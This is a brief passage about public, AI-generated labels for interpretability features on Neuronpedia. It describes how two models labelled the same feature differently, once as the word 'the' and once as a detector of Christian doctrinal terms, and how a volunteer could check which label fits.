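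Members of the public have used the labels, as the commenter with the letter-counting problem did, and can request new ones. Neuronpedia hosts features from the search for misaligned personas in open-weight models. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one of these features "the", while o4-mini, at a user's request, described the same feature as a detector of Christian doctrinal terms. A volunteer could test both labels by comparing the feature's activations on religious passages and on ordinary sentences containing "the".
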